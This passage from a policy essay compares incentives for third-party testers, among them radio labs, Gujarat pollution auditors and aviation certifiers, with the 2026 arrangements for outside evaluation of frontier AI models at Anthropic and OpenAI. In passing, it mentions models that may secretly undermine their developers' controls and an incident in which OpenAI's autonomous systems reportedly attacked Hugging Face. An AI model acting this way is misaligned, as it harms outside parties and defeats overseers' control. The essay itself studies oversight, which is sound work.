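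The camera maker chooses and pays its tester, and neighbours seldom trace interference back to the camera, but it is doubtful that a strict tester loses much business. A maker whose camera complies has little to fear from strictness, and may be glad if the tester finds a fault before the factory has made 100,000 units. Strictness mainly drives away clients whose products are close to the limit or over it. These clients may be a minority, but they have the most reason to shop around, so the worst products will tend to end up with the most lenient testers.

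Reputation can make testers stricter if buyers trust some laboratories more than others. But people who buy cameras don't know who tested them, and a TCB must accept data from any recognised laboratory, so a good reputation adds little to the value of a laboratory's report. A laboratory can also become known among manufacturers for being lenient.

Liability works best when a victim can identify the faulty test and prove that it caused the harm, which is difficult with radio interference. The FCC said in April 2026 that a laboratory submitting false results may be breaking the rule that requires truthful statements to the agency. The FCC could therefore hold a laboratory responsible even if no victim sues.

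Losing recognition would end a laboratory's FCC business, but how much that deters leniency depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the loss would cost a laboratory ten years' profit, and a lenient laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of being caught each year. The expected annual cost of leniency is then 10 per cent of a year's profit, so leniency pays if it raises annual profit by more than that.

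### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the net effect of these pressures comes from factories in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The case began when farmers sued over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported an experiment on these audits. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

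The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. Even so, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

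Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the Board's help. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they picked 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

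- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

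Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, so that the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
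| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors' readings could have clustered just below the limit because plants were aiming for that level, but then the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

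The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, partly because the same firms behaved differently under it and not only because honest firms joined. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants they had been assigned than at plants that had hired them. Roughly 30 per cent of plants filed no audit report in each year, but adjusting for this made the estimated effect only slightly smaller.

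About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. This result is less certain than the one on false reports. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

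The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones. More honest audits probably made a difference at those plants because the Board was likely to act on the results. When it found a plant at more than ten times a limit, over 70 per cent of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities such as electricity. For plants less than 50 per cent over, the figure was under 10 per cent.

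### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment shows that the package of changes worked, but not how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The auditors also earned nearly twice the usual fee, so the effect of taking away a plant's choice of auditor can't be separated from the effect of better pay.

Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. At plants under the old system, auditors were more accurate when the colleges had recently checked another of their clients, probably because the auditors realised that their work at these plants might be checked too. Both findings are weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise the bonuses or the timing of the checks to test these effects.

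Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, checks on readings and a higher fee depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take the higher fee and still invent them. If plants can choose their auditors, an auditor still gains from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking. And an auditor assigned at random still needs a fee that covers the cost of measuring.

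Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. The Board's leadership approved the changes in 2012, and the court in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants have paid a fixed fee. But as of 2019 nobody was repeating the measurements on site. Officials did not explain why, and 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The permanent system lacks what may have been the most important part of the package, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that the permanent system works.

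India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave the fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment.

### Self-declaration, company staff and announced visits

Removing the outside tester saves money, but then the regulator has to trust the seller. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested one such scheme, Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient products. Its report, *Energy Star Program* (2010), describes how investigators set up four fake companies and submitted 20 products that didn't exist. Energy Star certified 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It approved a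 computer monitor within 30 minutes. It rejected two products and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

Only four of the 20 products needed any independent verification. The control worked in two of those cases because a specific firm chosen by Energy Star had to do the checking. That fits the Gujarat result, but two cases are few, and any honest tester would have asked to see the product, no matter who chose the tester. GAO also did not examine the programme's tests of products already in shops, which might have caught an inefficient refrigerator later. Wendt reports in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that Energy Star revamped its certification process after the investigation. From 2011 it required independent certification but let the manufacturer choose the certifier, much as the FCC does.

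In aviation, by contrast, a manufacturer's own employees do some of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long lacked the staff to check every part of a new airliner. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed the employees who approved parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. One of those designs was the 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the nose down automatically. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

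The House transportation committee published its final report in September 2020. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

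Testers employed by a manufacturer risk more by reporting bad news than outside testers do, because they could lose a career rather than a client. The FCC avoids this problem in certification by barring manufacturers from becoming telecommunication certification bodies (TCBs). The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX. The two 737 MAX crashes had several causes, and the FAA's own staff also failed to understand how powerful the plane's MCAS flight-control software had become, so the case doesn't show that independent reviewers would have caught the flaw. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers select for this work, but the manufacturers still pay their salaries.

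A certifier that is independent of the manufacturer can still miss fraud if it checks the wrong things. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP paid, had approved PIP's quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the European Union's Court of Justice, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or had the implants themselves examined. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

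Payment may have had little to do with this failure. PIP deceived its certifier, and a government-assigned certifier that relied on the same documents and announced its visits would probably have missed the fraud too. The court held that European law did not generally require surprise visits or tests of the implants. The rules now require certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

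The case also shows how slowly liability can work. A French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and another appeal court found it negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light.

### Laboratories and certifiers under one owner

In April 2026, the FCC decided to let TCBs keep reviewing reports from laboratories under the same ownership, but it did not explain why. Its order cites comments from three testing companies on banning this, but does not give their arguments.

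The argument for a ban is that the review exists to catch the laboratory's mistakes. A TCB that rejects a sister laboratory's report embarrasses a colleague, and the parent company may lose a client who buys both services. An employee who reviews reports from the same engineers every week may also come to trust them too much.

A TCB may, however, find it easier to get raw data from a sister laboratory and to question its engineers. Many manufacturers like to buy testing and certification together, and separating them could add cost and delay. Banning TCBs from certifying equipment tested by their sister laboratories would still leave the larger conflict of interest, because an unrelated TCB also wants the manufacturer's repeat business.

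If the FCC banned only sister laboratories, a company could merge its laboratory into its TCB and carry on as before. An effective ban would therefore have to cover a TCB's in-house testing too.

The FCC could find out whether common ownership matters by comparing how often devices fail post-market surveillance when the laboratory and TCB share an owner and when they do not. Its records show which laboratory tested each device and which TCB approved it, and since 2025 both have had to report their main owners. Most samples currently go back to the original laboratory for retesting, so the comparison would be fair only if someone else retested them.

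### A few large clients

An AI tester would have fewer clients than a radio laboratory. If a radio laboratory has 300 clients that each pay the same amount and loses one, its income falls by a third of 1 per cent. An AI tester with five such clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left, and might have to lay off staff.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the tester. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

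Qualified AI testers are scarce too, and scarcity can help them. If the law required an outside test and only three organisations could do it, a developer would find it hard to shop around. But if testing is voluntary, the developer can skip it. Scarcity also weakens the threat of losing recognition, because removing one of three testers might delay every new model.

When there are only a few testers, each one's reputation is more visible. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can improve audits even when clients hire the auditors, and they report some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more, even in Gujarat. But they add that American experience shows a concentrated market doesn't keep reports reliable without a regulator's oversight.

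Besides paying a tester, an AI developer can reward it with early access to a model, computing power, and information about the model's training. A tester may need these to examine the model properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A tester that charges nothing may still soften a report so that the developer will invite it back. The terms vary by contract, and outsiders rarely see them.

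### Would the proposed remedies work for AI?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, and standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and call for work on other ways of paying auditors. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have direct experience of these problems, but their employers could also gain from more demand for audits.

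Disclosing who pays the tester is easy and worthwhile, but it mainly helps readers decide which reports to distrust. It was already common knowledge in Gujarat that the plants paid their auditors, and the auditors still wrote false reports.

A pooled fee would give testers less reason to please the developers whose models they test. Each developer would pay into a common fund under a formula set in advance, perhaps based on its size or the number of models it releases, and the fund would pay the testers. The payments would have to be compulsory, because testers would still need to please a developer that supplied half the money and could withdraw it. Developers should not control the fund, since they might all prefer lenient tests.

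Setting the price would be harder than in Gujarat, where the researchers could estimate the cost of an audit from standard sampling charges. Nobody knows in advance how long it will take to investigate a new model that behaves strangely. A flat fee would encourage a tester to stop early, so the fund should pay for the staff time and computing power used, up to a limit that the regulator could raise.

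The same question applies to those who check the testers' work. Brundage and colleagues also want somebody to check the quality of the audits, and they list AI companies among those that should pay for this. The companies could contribute through the same compulsory fund, but they should not choose the checkers.

If the regulator assigned testers, developers could not choose their own. But with so few testers, a purely random draw could send a model to a team that lacks the right skills, since an expert in computer security may know little about biological weapons. The regulator could instead draw at random from the testers qualified in each subject. Even if only one is qualified, the developer cannot replace it with a more lenient one. When several are qualified, random assignment also keeps the regulator from favouring particular testers, which is one reason Gujarat uses software to make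 its assignments.

A developer could fairly object to a tester that might have weak security or close ties to a competitor, so it should be able to give its reasons and let the regulator decide. A new tester also needs time to learn how a company's systems work. For complex audits like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. Two or three years might be reasonable for AI, as long as the developer has no say in whether the tester is reappointed. The regulator would also have to set the terms of access, because none of this would work if the developer could still decide how much the tester was allowed to see.

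A tester's employee who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to avoid offending it, however the tester gets paid. A cooling-off period of a year before the employee could take such a job would weaken that incentive. A similar wait for people moving from a developer to a tester would stop them from assessing their own recent work. But the few people able to test frontier models often have experience at a developer, so a long wait could leave testers short of staff. A narrower rule could let new employees start at once but keep them away from their former employer's models. Gujarat's old three-year limit on auditing the same plant was also meant to stop auditors and clients from becoming too close, but it did not prevent widespread false reporting.

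The proposals to change who chooses and pays the tester would be more convincing if they included repeat testing, which Gujarat left out. Rechecking a fifth of all audits would not be enough for AI. If developers released ten major models a year, a second team would recheck only two, too few to show which testers were careless. It would be better to repeat a random fifth of the tests on every model, chosen after the first tester had submitted its results. The first tester would then know that someone would check part of its work every time, but not which part.

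## Who tests frontier AI models before release today?

As of December 2026, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) each choose the private organisations that examine their models, and negotiate what each one may see and publish. No public body assigns testers to AI developers, and no common fund pays the testers. The American and British governments also test some models, with the developers' consent.

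### Tests of the finished model

Giving an outside group access to a finished model shortly before its release is the closest equivalent to sending a camera to a laboratory. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and what risks they pose, does this kind of testing. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and in 2026 it published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

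Two government bodies run similar tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the agency that also proposes American TCBs for FCC recognition. The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science department. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results.

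A government tester doesn't need a developer's fees, and its staff may be able to draw on classified knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons. But the 2024 agreements were voluntary and gave the American institute no power to hold back a model.

Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks that tests of the finished model come too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company uses a model internally long before releasing it, and a badly behaved model could do damage there. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester who receives only the model cannot see. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than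 outsiders usually test.

Apollo was itself trying to become an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to some of its internal systems. Its argument is still good, because nobody can check a company's monitoring without seeing it.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person team from METR had begun to receive it. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that Anthropic provides computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team has. It withholds customer data, legally privileged communications and, in most cases, details of how its models are built. Anthropic considers those details a serious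 leak risk, because evaluators also work with its competitors, and thinks they seldom matter to a safety assessment. The six work under a contract that separates them from METR's other staff.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level get only what Anthropic thinks a narrow question requires, and they need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR, at the top level, can also publish without approval and has much deeper access. Anthropic can still require METR to remove material in predefined categories. Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

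METR's largest published study of Anthropic so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction can matter. It examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR employees eleven weeks. METR's staff interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times, reviewed the company's internal figures, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

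Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in the October announcement. The work began in August, before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

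Readers therefore know what METR concluded but cannot check it. The FCC keeps the Wi-Fi camera's circuit diagram secret but publishes the measurements. That division is harder for an AI company, because the measurements themselves may be valuable to a competitor.

METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low but, as 春夏冬 reports, attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards.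 Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

In November, METR again accepted that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR could only publish its opinion, whereas a TCB could refuse to certify a camera it thought might be over the limit.

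In all these reviews, METR criticized some of Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its overall verdict. This may be because Anthropic's verdicts were right. A harder test of METR's independence would be a case where METR thinks a model is too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagrees.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before the October announcement, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have a conflict of interest in auditing someone they had lived with or dated. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these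 ties have not silenced it. Gyges is right about METR's authority, since the arrangement exists because Anthropic agreed to it.

Payment is less of a problem here because donors fund METR. It took no money from Anthropic for the study of research speed, although it used free tokens (the units AI companies charge by when people use their models).

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In July, SecureBio, which works on biological threats, published a trial review of Anthropic's February assessment of chemical and biological risk. It received the unredacted assessment, 110 pages of further material and answers to more than 70 questions, but Anthropic could veto the result. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government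 in the long run, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a separate task:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of the team as six people, working inside OpenAI for four months.
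- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

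Goodfire's role is the least like an outside tester's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, and cited a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer. But the FCC bars a TCB from designing the kind of product it certifies, and Goodfire would have a similar conflict of interest if it later had to judge training it had helped to fix.

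The other three are more independent, within limits. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more than the agreed material, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, Transluce's public findings will leave out the models where those risks are greatest. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

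Apollo's terms let it publish information from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unflattering.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors,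 and that they can ask to speak to people not on the list.

The approved list matters because insiders are often the first to know about a problem, as they were at the radio laboratories that copied data. An OpenAI employee who is not on the list could not discuss such a problem with Apollo in any depth without the company finding out. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily brought in capable outsiders, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise, a conclusion that is hard to dispute on the published terms.

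### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

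1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

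The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

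Companies must hire an auditor by the December deadline, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines also don't tie an audit to the release of a model. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, release two models in January and receive its first audit report in the summer without missing a deadline.

The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. According to the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire one "to monitor model safety". An accounting firm might be good at checking that a company investigates every alarm from its monitoring system, but finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes biologists. The "minimum internal standards" are vague too. The companies have agreed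 to meet regularly to develop common standards, but the word "internal" suggests that each will have its own in January.

The accord's biggest gap is that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, an article in *Fortune*, Avani Desai (2026) complained that it also fails to define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A company might choose a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and still get a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and an independent review of the auditors' work.

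Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain customers if accreditation were required. The criticism is still right, and OpenAI's programme illustrates it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping its commitments under the accord. But the accord provides no way to tell whether an unpaid six-week pilot or Goodfire's help with debugging counts as hiring an external auditor.

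Accreditation would keep out firms that don't know how to test a model, but, as with the copied radio reports, it would not guarantee honest results. The independent review Desai also wants would help more with honesty if the reviewers repeated some of the tests.

### How the arrangements compare

| | Access | Who pays | What the developer can remove or delay | Who can publish | Can the outsider stop a release? |
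|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Donors fund METR, which took no fee for its autumn study | Material in set categories, as judged by Anthropic | METR, without approval | No |
| SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic | Narrower than METR's | Anthropic pays Accenture | More than with METR; it could veto SecureBio's July review | The evaluators, with less freedom than METR | No |
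| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreed separately with each | Transluce takes no fee | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for delays | The assessors, but Transluce not on internal-only models | No |
| US and British government institutes | Some models before release, by consent | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement with each developer | The institutes have published some results | No |
| Auditors under the accord | Left to each company | The company that hires them | Left to each company | Left to each company; the board committee receives the reports | No |

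Outsiders have some influence over a release, but the company makes the decision. A critical report just before a release could embarrass the company into waiting or give its board a reason to intervene. However, a company in a close race with competitors has a strong reason to go ahead.

### Which of the FCC's roles exist for AI?

The laboratory has the clearest counterpart in AI. METR, Apollo, Transluce and the government institutes all test models or examine a developer's tests. In some ways the embedded teams go further than a radio laboratory, which measures a sample and never sees how the manufacturer runs its business. But all these testers lack a shared set of methods and limits to test against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing, because AI companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor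 could show to be true or false.

Nobody fills the certifier's role. METR comes closest when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, because it reads the company's evidence and decides whether the conclusion follows, much as a TCB does with a test report. But Anthropic does not need METR's agreement to release a model. Legally, the current system is more like the FCC's Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, in which the supplier vouches for its own product. Under that procedure, however, the FCC sets the limits and can demand the test report.

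No one fills the accreditor's role either. Anthropic has published the qualities it looks for in an evaluator, including expertise and financial independence, but decides for itself who has them. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. That will help readers judge how much freedom Transluce had, but an accreditor would also have to examine its competence and could refuse to accredit it.

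The US government does only parts of the regulator's job. CAISI tests models, so it is more like a government laboratory than the FCC. The White House has persuaded six companies to accept a timetable, but the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken its promise to the president but will face no penalty under the accord.

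## How would private certification of AI work under current proposals?

Several proposals would create the certifiers, accreditors and regulators that AI testing now lacks. They differ on who sets the standard, who licenses the testers, what legal effect a certificate has and who can revoke it. The legal effect matters most. An FCC grant permits the sale of a radio, but an AI certificate could instead help the developer in court or just inform the public.

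### Regulatory markets

The oldest of these designs gives private bodies the most power. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulation from one of them. The government would set the outcomes, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve them, perhaps by developing monitoring hardware, risk assessment tools or complaint procedures.

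A private regulator would have a much bigger job than a TCB, because it would write the detailed rules itself rather than apply limits written by the FCC. An AI company would need a licensed regulator in order to operate, and that regulator could discipline the company. The government could withdraw the regulator's licence.

Several private regulators would compete for each company's business, which seems to encourage leniency. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that these regulators could compete by finding cheaper or quicker methods, but not on how far they achieve public goals, because the government sets those. The government can hold them to its goals only if it can measure the results and credibly threaten to revoke their licences. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to develop the expertise to do this.

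One proposal gives the example of banking, where a government could set a threshold for consumers' access to credit and check whether each regulator's clients meet it. Rare disasters are much harder to use as a measure. Suppose the clients of a lax regulator have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and the clients of a strict one have a 0.2 per cent chance. Over five years, the lax regulator has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the strict one 99 per cent. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish them, and the government would have to judge them by tests and near misses.

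How a government pays the regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of regulatory markets, warns against paying them only for catching unsafe companies. Companies would learn how closely their regulator checks and behave accordingly, so a vigilant regulator would catch few offenders and earn little. The study favours paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This requires somebody to repeat some of the regulators' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

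### Independent verification organisations

American states have tried a more modest approach using independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a state designates to assess AI systems. Under a proposal from Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs and says it takes no corporate donations, an AI company could choose to have an IVO certify that it met a heightened standard of care in some area, such as children's safety. In return, the company would get some protection from liability (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025).

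California's SB 813 began as a version of this bargain. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. The certifiers could also have decertified a model later. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff rebutted the presumption. Plaintiffs normally have to prove negligence anyway, but the certificate would have given them more to disprove, often without access to the developer's files.

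The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 omits both the presumption and the certificates. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose IVOs and when it will suspend or remove them. The agency must consider misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. A tester that copied its reports, as the laboratory in Dongguan did, could therefore lose its designation.

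The agency will set criteria for IVOs, but the law does not require it to set limits that a model must meet. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and methods. Two IVOs could use different tests on the same model, reach different conclusions and both keep their designation. An earlier version would have required the state to develop standards for assessing AI models. A mid-2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described audits against an "advanced safety standard", but the final definition covers only the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

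Under SB 813, no developer has to use an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Read literally, the clause applies whether or not the audit went well, though a plaintiff would presumably show the court a bad result. The effect resembles the "prima facie evidence" that Congress let the FCC accept from private certifiers, but a TCB's certificate is evidence to a regulator about a radio's compliance, while a developer could use an audit as evidence against a person who says that its AI harmed them.

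Newsom also approved a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An executive order aims to place independent verifiers inside frontier developers, Newsroom America reported in September. SB 813 expressly does not require developers to admit these verifiers, so the plan probably depends on the developers' consent or on another law.

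Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot scheme in 2026 as part of HB 5222. The state's consumer protection department would approve up to five IVOs, and a company whose model passed verification would gain what Fathom calls evidentiary support in civil lawsuits. The University of Connecticut would then evaluate the pilot and advise on whether to keep it and whether to accept verification from other states. Accepting other states' verification would resemble the FCC's mutual recognition agreements, and it matters because a developer usually releases a model in every state at once. In April, Virginia's governor signed a law that Fathom (2026) describes as the first to advance the idea, but the law only directs a state commission to study it.

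### Audits of the whole company

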